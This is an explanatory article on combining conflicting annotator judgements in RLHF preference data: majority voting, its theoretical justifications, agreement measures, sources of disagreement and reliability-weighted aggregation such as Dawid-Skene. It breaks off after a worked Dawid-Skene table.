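# Combining conflicting human preference judgements: majority voting, its alternatives, and what happens to outlying annotators

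## Preference judgements and why they conflict

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for shaping how a language model behaves after its initial training on text. Annotators, whom companies hire or recruit, read two responses to the same prompt and say which is better. Each such choice is a preference judgement. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these judgements, and its scores are then used to train the language model. The method caught on because most people can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody can write down in full what makes an answer good.

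Annotators often disagree, but training needs one signal, so someone has to choose an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns several people's judgements into one label, score or ranking. Majority vote is the simplest. Other rules give some annotators more weight than others, discard judgements that lie far from the rest, merge whole rankings, or leave the reward model to handle the conflict. What happens to outvoted annotators depends on the rule. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey the subject using voting theory and criticise engineers for tending to treat the choice as a technical detail when it determines trade-offs between people's values.

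### One comparison from start to finish

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes most of the process NVIDIA used to build one of its preference datasets. The prompts came from collections of real conversations between people and chatbots. For each prompt, two language models from a set of 17 each wrote a response. Three to five annotators independently read both responses and rated their preference from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better), with a sentence or two of justification. The scale has no zero, so an annotator who finds the two responses equally good still has to favour one, unless neither is valid, for which there is a separate option. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part.

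Suppose five annotators give −2, −1, −1, 1 and 3. Wang and colleagues keep the three judgements closest to one another, here −2, −1 and −1. The average is −1.33, which rounds to −1, so the stored label is "response 1 is slightly better". The 1 and the 3 don't affect the label, even though the annotator who gave the 3 thought response 2 was much better. If even the closest three judgements lie more than two points apart, they discard the pair. If the average rounds to zero, they keep the pair in the published data but don't train the reward model on it.

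The reward model in this case is Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, with an extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of a response into a single number. Scores become predictions through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula in which the chance that response A beats response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

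Equal scores give a 50% probability of winning. A one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the winners in the data.

The last step is to train the language model. It writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. Wang and colleagues did this with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct itself. Its score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, and from 8.29 to 9.24 on MT Bench, a smaller test of conversations. These gains show that the stored labels can change a model a lot. But other language models grade both benchmarks, so the gains are not direct evidence that the annotators, especially the outvoted ones, would like the new model better.

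Narrow majorities can also move a language model further than the vote would suggest. Developers normally penalise the model for drifting from its starting point, and the weaker the penalty, the more a small difference in reward score matters. In the ideal case described by Halpern and colleagues, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(β × score), where β grows as the penalty weakens. Suppose the starting model writes two responses equally often, and annotators split 60–40 between them. A reward model that has learned this split exactly scores the two responses about 0.41 apart. With β at 1, the trained model writes the favoured response 60% of the time. With β at 5, it does so 88% of the time. With β at 10, the figure is 98%, so the 40% of annotators who preferred the other response would see it about one time in sixty.

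### Outlying judgements and outlier annotators

The 3 in the example above is an outlying judgement, one that lies far from the others on the same item, whatever the reason. The annotator might have misread the prompt, or spotted a mistake that everyone else missed. An outlier annotator is a person whose judgements regularly differ from the rest across many items. Most careful people produce an outlying judgement now and then without being outlier annotators.

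Outlier annotators are of at least two kinds, careless ones and ones who hold a minority view, and counting disagreements with the majority does not distinguish them. A minority view is a stable preference shared by less than half of the annotator pool, the people from whom a dataset's annotators are drawn, so the same person could be in the majority in a different pool. Suppose one annotator always clicks on response 1 without reading, while another reads everything and always prefers the shorter response. If the responses are in random order and the majority prefers the shorter one in half of the pairs, each annotator will agree with the majority in about 50 of 100 comparisons. Their individual choices would show the difference, because the first annotator's choices follow position on the screen and the second's follow length, but an agreement score records neither.

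Careless annotators can be hard to identify from their labels. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets in which earlier quality checks had flagged 19 of 123 and 40 of 207 annotators as careless. Most of the flagged annotators had labels that looked like anyone else's. Those who did stand out tended to repeat one answer rather than answer at random, and filters for unusual labels often removed honest dissenters instead.

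Annotators may also disagree because they interpret the question differently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. All three could be attentive and consistent, and might even agree about each response if told which quality to judge, so the remedy is a clearer question. Ghafouri and colleagues also find that some people score the same content differently on different occasions, which leaves no stable preference for any rule to count.

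### The two aims of combining

There are two quite different reasons to combine judgements, and much of the argument about outvoted annotators arises because people have different reasons in mind.

One aim of combining judgements is to estimate a fact that every annotator is trying to report. For example, a prompt asks for a program that sorts a list, and one response works while the other crashes. Some annotators overlook the bug, so five reports are a better guide than one. The dissenters are wrong, and discarding their votes loses nothing of value. The other aim is to settle a difference between people who want different things. Suppose a prompt asks for a bedtime story, and one response is gentle while the other is funny. Three out of five annotators like the funny one, but the other two have not overlooked anything.

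Asking more annotators about the program brings the estimate closer to the truth, as long as they are right more often than not and don't all make the same mistake. Asking a thousand more about the story only gives a more precise estimate of the 60 to 40 split, and somebody still has to decide how to treat the preferences of the 40%.

Standard RLHF pursues the first aim. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes its methods as assuming a true reward function that people's preferences reflect, apart from noise. Halpern and colleagues accept that this has worked well on tasks where annotators largely agree. They object to extending it to questions on which people's values differ, where the supposed estimate becomes a collective decision that nobody has openly made.

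A company can reasonably respond by writing guidelines that define "better" and asking annotators to apply them, whatever their own tastes. Disagreement is then error by definition. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) calls this the prescriptive approach, as opposed to the descriptive approach, which surveys what individual annotators believe. It recommends that dataset makers explicitly choose one of the two. HelpSteer3-Preference is partly prescriptive. Its guidelines tell annotators to penalise a response in the wrong language and to check that code has enough comments, so an annotator who disregards comments is doing the task incorrectly.

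But guidelines can't settle every judgement. Wang and colleagues give the example of an engaging story, where creativity, pace and plot all matter and nobody can verify any of them. They drop any pair on which their annotators disagree widely, reasoning that either the task was too subjective or someone missed something important. Subjectivity concerns the second aim and a missed detail concerns the first, but the filter removes the pair in both cases.

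### Measuring agreement

How much disagreement is there? Researchers measure inter-annotator agreement, meaning how often annotators give the same judgement, and they usually correct it for chance, because two people who toss coins will agree on half of all pairs. The best-known correction is Cohen's kappa, for which *Measuring agreement among several raters* gives the formula

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

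where Po is the share of items on which two annotators agree and Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than luck.

Two annotators might judge the same 100 pairs and both choose response 1 on 40 pairs and response 2 on 30. They then agree on 70 pairs, so Po is 0.70. On another 20 pairs the first annotator chooses response 1 and the second chooses response 2, and on the last 10 they do the reverse. The first annotator has therefore chosen response 1 on 60 pairs and the second on 50. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* explains that Cohen's chance figure assumes both annotators keep their overall proportions but assign their answers at random. They would then both choose response 1 on 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of pairs and response 2 on 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so Pe is 0.50. Kappa is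 (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, which means their agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

The correction for chance agreement is largest when annotators choose one response much more often than the other. If two annotators each choose response 1 in 90 of 100 pairs, their expected agreement by chance is 82%, so an actual agreement of 84% gives a kappa of only 0.11.

On a strength scale, "slightly better" against "much better" is a smaller conflict than "much better" against "much worse". Preference datasets with such scales therefore generally use quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale. On a five-point scale, judgements four steps apart count 16 times as heavily as judgements one step apart. To interpret the resulting value, many fields use bands from the statisticians Landis and Koch, in which 0.21 to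 0.40 is "fair" and 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, an orthopaedic study that uses the bands, describes them as arbitrary.

The stage at which researchers compute the figure matters at least as much. For *HelpSteer2*, the predecessor of the NVIDIA dataset above, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to rate each response separately for helpfulness and other qualities. They measured a weighted kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness in the first round of collection. It rose to 0.706 after they clarified the guidelines, kept only the three closest ratings for each item and removed the ratings of annotators who rarely agreed with others. It reached 0.791 after they dropped the pairs that still showed wide disagreement. By the end, they had removed about half of all the annotations. The corresponding figure for HelpSteer3-Preference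 is 0.890, also after filtering. Some of the rise in HelpSteer2 must be real improvement, since annotators had better instructions, but some follows from the filtering itself, because removing judgements that disagree raises agreement among the rest. The published numbers do not separate the two effects, so a high kappa on a finished dataset is weak evidence that the annotators judged the responses similarly.

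### What annotators disagree about

Most public preference datasets contain either one annotator's judgement per pair of responses or a label that already combines several, which makes disagreement hard to study. For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained and released the individual judgements behind two such datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators, who could call a tie or mark one response as slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, including those NVIDIA had dropped, each with three to five annotators. These annotators had rated each response separately, so Zhang and colleagues took the difference between the two ratings as the preference, counting one point as slight and two or more as significant.

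Zhang and colleagues called a pair diverging when its annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs on which everyone had marked only ties or slight preferences. About 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Weighted kappa is 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, both of which count as "fair" agreement. Some of the disagreements are strong. In 74 of 500 MultiPref pairs that they set aside for testing, at least one annotator significantly preferred one response and at least one other significantly preferred the alternative. The same was true of 69 of 576 HelpSteer2 pairs.

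Ordinary carelessness could produce shares in this region, so the shares alone do not show that people want different things. If every pair had a right answer and each annotator independently got it wrong one time in ten, four annotators would split on 34% of pairs and three would split on 27%. Some of the gap between the two datasets may therefore come from MultiPref having more annotators on most pairs.

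So the causes of disagreement matter more than the totals. Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to test whether they could apply the list consistently.

| Cause | What the annotators split over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
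| Format | Lists, headings or plain paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Task underspecification | Which of two fair readings of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Refuse vs. refuse | Which way of declining is better | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | How cautious to be with a sensitive request | 16% | 0% |
| Errors | A mistake that some annotators missed or minded less | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
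| Complexity | How much expertise to assume in the reader | 10% | 10% |
| Comply vs. refuse | Whether to do what the user asked | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt the task or call it impossible | 4% | 4% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because a pair can have more than one cause. Length is the most common cause in both. In one MultiPref pair, the user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one response is 356 words long while the other is 53. Sensible people could prefer either. The same is true of underspecified prompts. For example, when a user tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, one response describes the server in the first person, while the other shows a command prompt and waits for input. HelpSteer2's zeros under safety and refusals are probably due to its prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from a collection that Anthropic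 built around harmful requests, whereas NVIDIA told HelpSteer2's annotators to flag unsafe content.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste and only a minority from error. They estimate that over 75% of disagreements involve things like length, complexity or the interpretation of a vague prompt. This contradicts the assumption behind standard reward models, and the models they trained favoured one response about as firmly when annotators were split as when they agreed.

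The conclusion is plausible, but the method supports a slightly weaker one. The error rows cover mistakes in the responses, such as an invented fact, that some annotators missed or chose to forgive. No row covers annotators who clicked without thinking. A researcher who looks for the cause of a split afterwards will nearly always find a possible one, because two language model responses nearly always differ in length or layout. A random click on the necklace pair would have been recorded as a disagreement about verbosity. The 14% and 24% are therefore not upper limits on the noise in the data. The samples are also small, and a figure of 14% from a hundred pairs could easily be off by seven points. The three researchers sometimes disagreed too, with a kappa of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 when they compared their full sets of causes. The table does show that most split pairs contain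 something reasonable people could differ over. Finding out whether the same people would differ again in the same direction would require asking them twice.

### What a forced choice leaves out

An annotator who picks response 1 might think response 2 is terrible, or might think it is good and like it only slightly less. Their choice alone doesn't distinguish these cases. A scale for the strength of the preference helps, and so does the option of a tie. MultiPref allowed ties, but HelpSteer3-Preference did not.

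Without a tie option, indifference can turn into a preference. Suppose three annotators find two responses equally good, and each marks one of them as "slightly better" on the toss of a coin. One time in four all three coins fall the same way. The three judgements then average to a full point, and the pair goes into training under the HelpSteer3-Preference rules as a unanimous slight preference, though nobody had any preference at all. (When the coins split two to one, the average rounds to zero and the pair drops out.)

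In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed Malaysian participants a prompt with three responses and asked separately whether each response was acceptable. Participants could accept all three, or none. The prompts dealt with matters such as religion, language and workplace rules, on which Malaysians of different backgrounds may well disagree. Chua and colleagues give the date of the country's independence as an example. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, while Malaysia, with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed in 1963. Either year can be a fair answer, but a direct comparison selects only one.

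The final data cover 20 participants and 107 prompts, with three participants per prompt. Participants judged a set of three responses 321 times and accepted more than one response in 225 of those cases (70%). For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by at least two of the three participants. A rule that keeps only the most accepted response would discard the others, even those that a majority accepted. The rule also affects how the responses rank. When only the top response for each prompt counts, the first of the three wins 57 prompts, the second 36 and the third 14. When every response with majority approval counts, the totals are nearly equal, at 79, 80 and 73.

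Chua and colleagues interpret this as several legitimate points of view coexisting, and they quote participants' reasons for accepting the responses that lost. On a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, for instance, all three participants accepted some pragmatic advice, and two of them also accepted a response that weighed moral principle against career obligations. But the share of prompts with two or more majority-accepted responses is poor evidence for that interpretation. Participants accepted 65% of the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-accepted responses, almost exactly the observed share. If all three participants must accept a response, 21% of prompts have more than one such response, against roughly 18% from random acceptance. The lopsided count of winners is also unreliable,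 because 41% of prompts had a tie for first place that was broken by an arbitrary rule.

None of that changes the finding about individuals. When people were free to accept more than one response, they did so seven times out of ten. If they had been forced to choose, the data would have recorded one response as better than the others, and a reward model trained on it would have learned to push their scores apart.

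## Majority vote on a single comparison

Under majority vote, the response that more annotators chose becomes the label for the pair. In symbols, let vᵢ be the judgement of annotator i, with 1 for response A, −1 for response B and 0 for a tie. The rule f adds up the votes of all n annotators and keeps only the sign:

f(v₁, …, vₙ) = 1 if v₁ + … + vₙ > 0, 0 if the sum is 0, and −1 if the sum is below 0

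If each vote for A counts as +1 and each vote for B as −1, three votes for A and two for B add up to 1, while five votes for A add up to 5. The label is A in both cases.

Developers would probably use majority voting even if nobody had defended it, because it takes little effort and is easy to understand. Two theorems also support it, May's theorem on fair procedure and Condorcet's jury theorem on getting facts right.

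### May's theorem

Three annotators who must choose between A and B can vote in eight ways. A rule has to assign A, B or a tie to each of the eight, so by the formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, found conditions that eliminate all but one:

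- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible set of votes. In symbols, f(v₁, …, vₙ) has a value for every combination of votes.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who cast which vote. Reordering v₁, …, vₙ leaves f unchanged.
- Neutrality: neither response has a head start. If every vote flips, so does the result: f(−v₁, …, −vₙ) = −f(v₁, …, vₙ).
- Positive responsiveness: extra support never hurts a response, and it breaks ties. If f is 0 or 1 and some vᵢ rises while the other votes stay put, f becomes 1.

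Only majority vote meets all four conditions. Anonymity means that only the totals matter. Suppose A and B have equally many votes. Flipping every vote leaves the totals unchanged, so the result must stay the same, but neutrality requires it to reverse. The result must therefore be a tie, since no other result is its own reverse. Now suppose A leads by one vote. If one of A's supporters switched to "tie", the totals would be equal and the result would be a tie. When that annotator switches back, positive responsiveness gives the label to A. The same argument extends to larger leads one vote at a time, and neutrality covers the cases where B leads.

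Any other rule therefore violates at least one of these conditions. Counting some annotators more than others violates anonymity. Treating a response as harmful unless a large majority judges it harmless violates neutrality, though this can be justified, as with the presumption of innocence in court. Keeping a pair only when four out of five annotators agree violates positive responsiveness, because if two prefer A, two prefer B and one calls it a tie, the last annotator can switch to A without producing a label.

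However, May's conditions apply only to one pair at a time, so a rule can satisfy all four while the same 40% of annotators lose every vote across a dataset. The conditions also don't require the winning response to be good.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The argument from accuracy comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785. It applies only to questions with a right answer, such as which of two programs works. Condorcet assumed that each person is more likely to be right than wrong, and that whether one person is right doesn't affect the chance that another is. Under these assumptions, the majority is right more often than any one person, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

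Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) puts this formally. Let Rᵢ be the event that annotator i is right. The assumptions are:

- Competence: P(Rᵢ) = p for every annotator, with p > 1/2.
- Independence: the events R₁, R₂, … are independent of one another.

For an odd number n of annotators, the chance that the majority is right is then

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

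where k is the number of annotators who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. The theorem is that P(n) rises with n and tends to 1.

If each annotator is right 70% of the time, all three members of a panel are right with probability 0.7³ = 34.3%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%. A majority vote of three therefore produces the right label 78.4% of the time. The same calculation gives 83.7% for a panel of five and 92.2% for a panel of eleven.

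When a panel grows from three to five, the two new annotators can change the result only if the first three split 2–1 and both new annotators vote with the losing side. This corrects a wrong label in 9.3% of all pairs and overturns a right one in 4.0%, which is why accuracy rises by 5.3 points. The ratio of corrections to new errors is 7 to 3, the same as the odds that a single annotator is right.

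Real pooled judgements can show a similar gain. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers compare answers to 30 legal tasks. A language model had written the answers under instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. Individual lawyers picked the answer meant to be better in only 66.9% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues then pooled about 50 comparisons per task, using the Bradley-Terry model instead of a plain vote. The pooled order of the three levels had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match. The intended order may not match the answers' actual quality.

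### The same sum without a right answer

Now suppose that the comparison has no correct answer. In a large annotator pool, 70% of people prefer A-type stories and 30% prefer B-type stories. Every annotator reports their own taste without error, and the developer draws a fresh random panel for each pair. The same formula gives the chance that A wins a pair, but p is now the share of the pool that prefers A.

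| Annotators per pair | Labels for A | Labels for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 16.3% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 7.8% |

The right-hand column shows mistakes if A is the program that works, but it shows the minority's share of the labels if A is merely the more popular story. Paying for more annotators reduces it in both cases. In the story case, a developer who hires eleven people per pair in order to be careful therefore leaves the 30% with less influence than one who hires a single person.

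A Bradley-Terry reward model that learned the labels exactly would put A-type stories about 0.85 points ahead with one annotator per pair and 2.47 points ahead with eleven, although nobody's taste had changed. If the same panel judged every pair, instead of a new panel judging each one, the minority on it would win none of the labels rather than 7.8% of them.

A company might reply that it is asking a factual question, namely which response most people would prefer. That question has a right answer, A, and larger panels find it more reliably. The reply has some merit. If the model has to treat everyone alike, following the majority on any given pair disappoints the fewest people. Always writing A-type stories satisfies 70% of requests, while writing them 70% of the time and B-type stories 30% of the time satisfies only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%.

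The Rae–Taylor theorem assumes that each voter is equally likely to prefer either option, and gains 1 if the result matches their vote and 0 if it doesn't. Under these assumptions, majority vote gives each voter the best expected result of any rule that treats everyone alike. On a panel of three, for instance, an annotator is outvoted only if both colleagues disagree with them, so the result matches their vote 75% of the time. The equal-likelihood assumption is reasonable for annotators whose disagreements vary from one comparison to the next, but it fails for those with a stable minority preference, who have the most to lose. If two of the three always want short answers and the other always wants detail, the first two always get the result they voted for and the third never does.

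### Why the vote count cannot settle it

A 70–30 split caused by annotator error looks the same as one caused by differences in taste, even across many comparisons. Telling them apart requires other information, such as the annotators' reasons.

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) looked for such information in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. These are labels for single posts rather than preference judgements, but the problem is the same. Annotators split on 48.7% of the training posts. In the test set, 405 of the 950 split posts (42.6%) had only "hate speech" and "offensive" votes, so the annotators agreed that these posts were bad but disagreed about how bad.

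HateXplain's annotators had also highlighted the words they based their labels on. If dissenters were skimming, they should have highlighted different words from everyone else. Muhumuza and colleagues measured overlap as the number of words both annotators highlighted, divided by the number that at least one of them highlighted. On these posts, the overlap averaged 0.586 for pairs of annotators who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some pairs highlighted identical words but chose different labels.

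This makes careless reading a less likely explanation, and Muhumuza and colleagues favour the view that annotators draw the line between offensive and hateful in different places. The evidence is not conclusive, because even someone skimming a post will highlight its one obvious slur. An annotator who has misunderstood the guidelines' definition of hate speech would also highlight the right words but choose the wrong label. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that with three annotators, a 2–1 vote could still come from one person misreading the post.

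The question put to voters can also be ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a presidential election, in which voters could be choosing the candidate who best promotes the public good or the one who best satisfies citizens' preferences. An instruction to pick the "better" response is ambiguous in much the same way.

### Errors that annotators share

Even when there is a right answer, Condorcet's independence assumption is doubtful. Annotators who never meet can still make the same mistakes, because they read the same two responses and have similar habits of judgement. Keeping votes secret stops them from copying one another, but it doesn't prevent these shared mistakes.

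Suppose, for example, that annotators tend to prefer longer responses. In five out of six pairs the better response is the longer one, and each annotator is right 80% of the time. In the remaining pair the worse response is longer, and each annotator is right only 20% of the time. Annotators are right 70% of the time on average, as before, but a panel of three is now right in 76.4% of pairs, a panel of five in 79.5% and a panel of eleven in 82.6%. No panel, however large, can be right in more than five out of six pairs (83.3%).

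Average accuracy doesn't show how much worse majority voting does on pairs where length is misleading. On these pairs, a single annotator picks the better response 20% of the time, while the majority vote of a panel of eleven does so about 1% of the time. Anyone on the panel who wasn't misled by length is an outlying annotator on that pair, and the vote discards their judgement. Agreement rates don't reveal the problem, since annotators split 80–20 on the misleading pairs just as they do on the others.

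There is decent evidence that length has this kind of influence. In the data for *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of models that grade text, people judging relevance in Hindi preferred the longer response 85.6% of the time, though the longer responses may simply have been more relevant. Yang and colleagues ran a more informative test. In their original data, the answer meant to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so ranking the answers by word count would have produced almost exactly the lawyers' pooled order. For a follow-up, the researchers kept the excellent answers and regenerated the weaker ones to be longer than the excellent ones, by about as much as they had previously been shorter. Twelve of the lawyers returned and gave 300 judgements. They preferred the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% originally.

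To interpret the drop, Yang and colleagues assume that length helped the excellent answer before as much as it hurt it afterwards. Let L be the effect of length and Q the effect of everything else:

before: 0.5 + Q + L = 0.703
after: 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

Solving these gives 13.3 percentage points for L and 7.0 for Q, so about two thirds of the lawyers' original advantage over a coin toss was associated with length. The paper doesn't conclude that all of this was bias. A longer legal answer may contain more useful analysis, and regenerating the weaker answers may have improved them in ways other than length. The estimate for L is also rough because there were only twelve lawyers, and its 95% interval runs from 5.7 to 20.5 points.

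Annotators may also share a bias toward confident answers. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared outputs written to be more or less assertive. Annotators preferred the assertive ones, and assertiveness also distorted how they marked errors. In a pool of annotators with this bias, the majority would reliably outvote the person who noticed that a confident answer was wrong.

Such habits are not clearly errors. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where the public compares chatbots, lists length, emojis and a confident tone among the features that may sway votes. It treats many of these effects as ordinary tendencies of human judgement and finds the influence of style hard to separate from genuine preference. Preferring a long answer because it looks thorough is a mistake if the answer isn't thorough, but not if the voter simply likes long answers.

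When annotators are right less than half the time, the jury theorem implies that adding voters makes the majority less accurate. If the lawyers' true accuracy on such pairs were 43.7%, and they erred independently, a panel of three would be right 40.6% of the time and a panel of eleven 33.4% of the time, and no panel would do better than a single lawyer. A vote can also be less accurate than one person's judgement when annotators differ in skill. If an expert who is right 90% of the time votes with two people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 79.2% of the time, because the other two sometimes outvote the expert.

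### Ties and lost margins

Panels with an even number of people can tie. Four annotators who are each right 70% of the time split 2–2 on 26.5% of pairs. If the developer settles those ties with a coin toss, the labels are right 78.4% of the time, the same as with three annotators, so paying a fourth doesn't improve accuracy. If the developer drops the tied pairs instead, 88.6% of the remaining labels are right. But if the annotators disagree because their tastes differ, dropping ties also reduces the minority's share of the labels to 11.4%, because the minority made up half the panel on the dropped pairs. The developer could also ask a fifth person. The choice matters because the way developers handle disagreement can change how the trained model behaves.

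Letting annotators mark a tie creates a related problem for panels with an odd number of members. Suppose two of five annotators choose A, one chooses B and two mark a tie. A wins under May's definition because it has more votes than B, although most of the panel did not choose it. A developer who requires more than half of all the annotators to agree would have no label for this pair.

Majority vote also discards the margin. A 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote both become "A is better", although the 5–0 vote is much stronger evidence. Suppose either response was equally likely to be the right one beforehand, and each annotator is right 70% of the time. The chance that A is right is then 98.6% after a 5–0 vote but 70% after a 3–2 vote, because two of the votes for A cancel the two for B, leaving one person's judgement. Under these assumptions, 44% of the labels from panels of five would rest on a one-vote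 margin. In matters of taste, too, a nearly even division and a unanimous preference look identical in the training data.

A label decided by one vote also depends on who was asked. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated small panels judging whether content was harmful. Counting only the more consistent annotators, rather than all of them, changed the majority label for 17 prompts, and counting only the less consistent ones changed it for 11.

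Majority labels omit the margin of each vote, so a model trained on them can't recover it. Muhumuza and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, on the majority labels from HateXplain. On posts where annotators had split between "hate speech" and "offensive", the model's wrong predictions had an average confidence of 71%. These posts all had 2–1 votes, so at most one of the three annotators had chosen the model's answer. The obvious remedy to try is training on soft labels, which keep each answer's share of the vote.

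### How much each side cares

Majority vote gives a slight preference the same weight as a strong one. Suppose a user asks for help writing to a friend whose father has died. Response A includes a gentle joke and response B doesn't. Two annotators like the joke slightly, and each would gain 1 unit of well-being from A over B. The third finds it hurtful and would gain 5 units from B over A. A wins by two votes to one, even though choosing A produces a total gain of 2 units and choosing B would produce 5.

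A person's stake is how much they stand to gain or lose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed that when stakes differ, the rule that maximises total well-being weights each vote in proportion to the voter's stake. Here the weighted sum is 1 + 1 − 5 = −3, so B wins. Plain majority vote is guaranteed to maximise total well-being only when all stakes are equal.

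The traditional reply is that nobody can measure stakes. The economist Kenneth Arrow held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", and even if that goes too far as philosophy, annotation has a practical version of the problem. One person may call a response "much better" whenever they have a preference at all, while another uses the phrase only when the alternative is terrible. Averaging their ratings gives more influence to whoever uses stronger words. It also rewards exaggeration, whereas in a simple vote between two responses, an annotator who wants A to win can do no better than vote for A.

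But a developer who refuses to compare stakes still has to give each vote some weight, and equal weights give the best total only if the stakes are equal. Amartya Sen, another economist, argued that ranking social outcomes by how good they are may require comparing people's welfare, difficult as that is. A developer can partly address the problem by comparing each annotator's rating with the same person's ratings on other pairs, which shows whether the joke bothered the third annotator more than most things do, but not whether it bothered them more than it pleased the other two.

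## Weighting annotators by estimated reliability

If one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote of the three is less accurate than the best annotator alone. Giving the best annotator's vote more weight solves the problem, if the developer knows who that is. The correct answers are usually unknown, so statisticians have developed methods that estimate each annotator's reliability from the votes themselves.

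### How much a vote should count

Suppose the developer does know each annotator's accuracy, and that A and B are equally likely to be the better response. An annotator with accuracy p votes for A with probability p if A is better, and with probability 1 − p if B is better. A vote for A therefore multiplies the odds that A is better by p/(1 − p), and a vote for B divides them by the same amount. If annotators err independently, these factors multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

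log-odds that A is better = Σ vᵢ × log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

Here vᵢ is 1 for a vote for A and −1 for a vote for B. The label is A if the sum is positive, so each annotator's vote has weight log(p/(1 − p)). Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) note in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that no rule does better when errors are independent and the weights are accurate.

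An annotator at 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, and one at 0.6 has a weight of 0.41. Five annotators at 0.6 add up to 2.03, so the one at 0.9 outvotes all five, though with only a 54% chance of being right. An annotator at 0.5 has no weight, because their votes are no more informative than a coin toss. Below 0.5 the weight is negative (−0.85 at 0.3), so a vote for A counts as evidence for B. This makes sense for someone who has misread the instructions and marks the worse response each time.

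If all annotators are equally accurate, their weights are equal and the rule is the same as majority voting. On a panel of three, weighting changes the label only when one annotator's weight exceeds the combined weight of the other two. An annotator needs an accuracy above 0.845 to outweigh two colleagues at 0.7, and above 0.941 to outweigh two at 0.8. Weighting will therefore change few labels on small panels of similarly accurate annotators.

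### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had patient records in mind, where any entry may be wrong and the true answer may be unavailable. Their method works in rounds:

1. Guess the labels, usually by majority vote.
2. Score each annotator against the guessed labels.
3. Work out the labels again, weighting each vote by its annotator's score and keeping the probability of each answer.
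4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo judge the same 100 pairs. They all agree on 60. Ana disagrees with the other two on 5 pairs, Ben on 10 and Cleo on 25. The table follows a simple version of the method in which each annotator has a single accuracy.

| Round | Ana's accuracy | Ben's accuracy | Cleo's accuracy | Chance that Ana is right when she dissents |
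|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 90.0% | 75.0% | 41% |
| 2 | 95.2% | 88.8% | 71.9% | 49% |
| 3 | 95.6% | 88.3% | 71.4% | 53% |
| Final | 98.3% | 86.2% | 70.7% | 79% |

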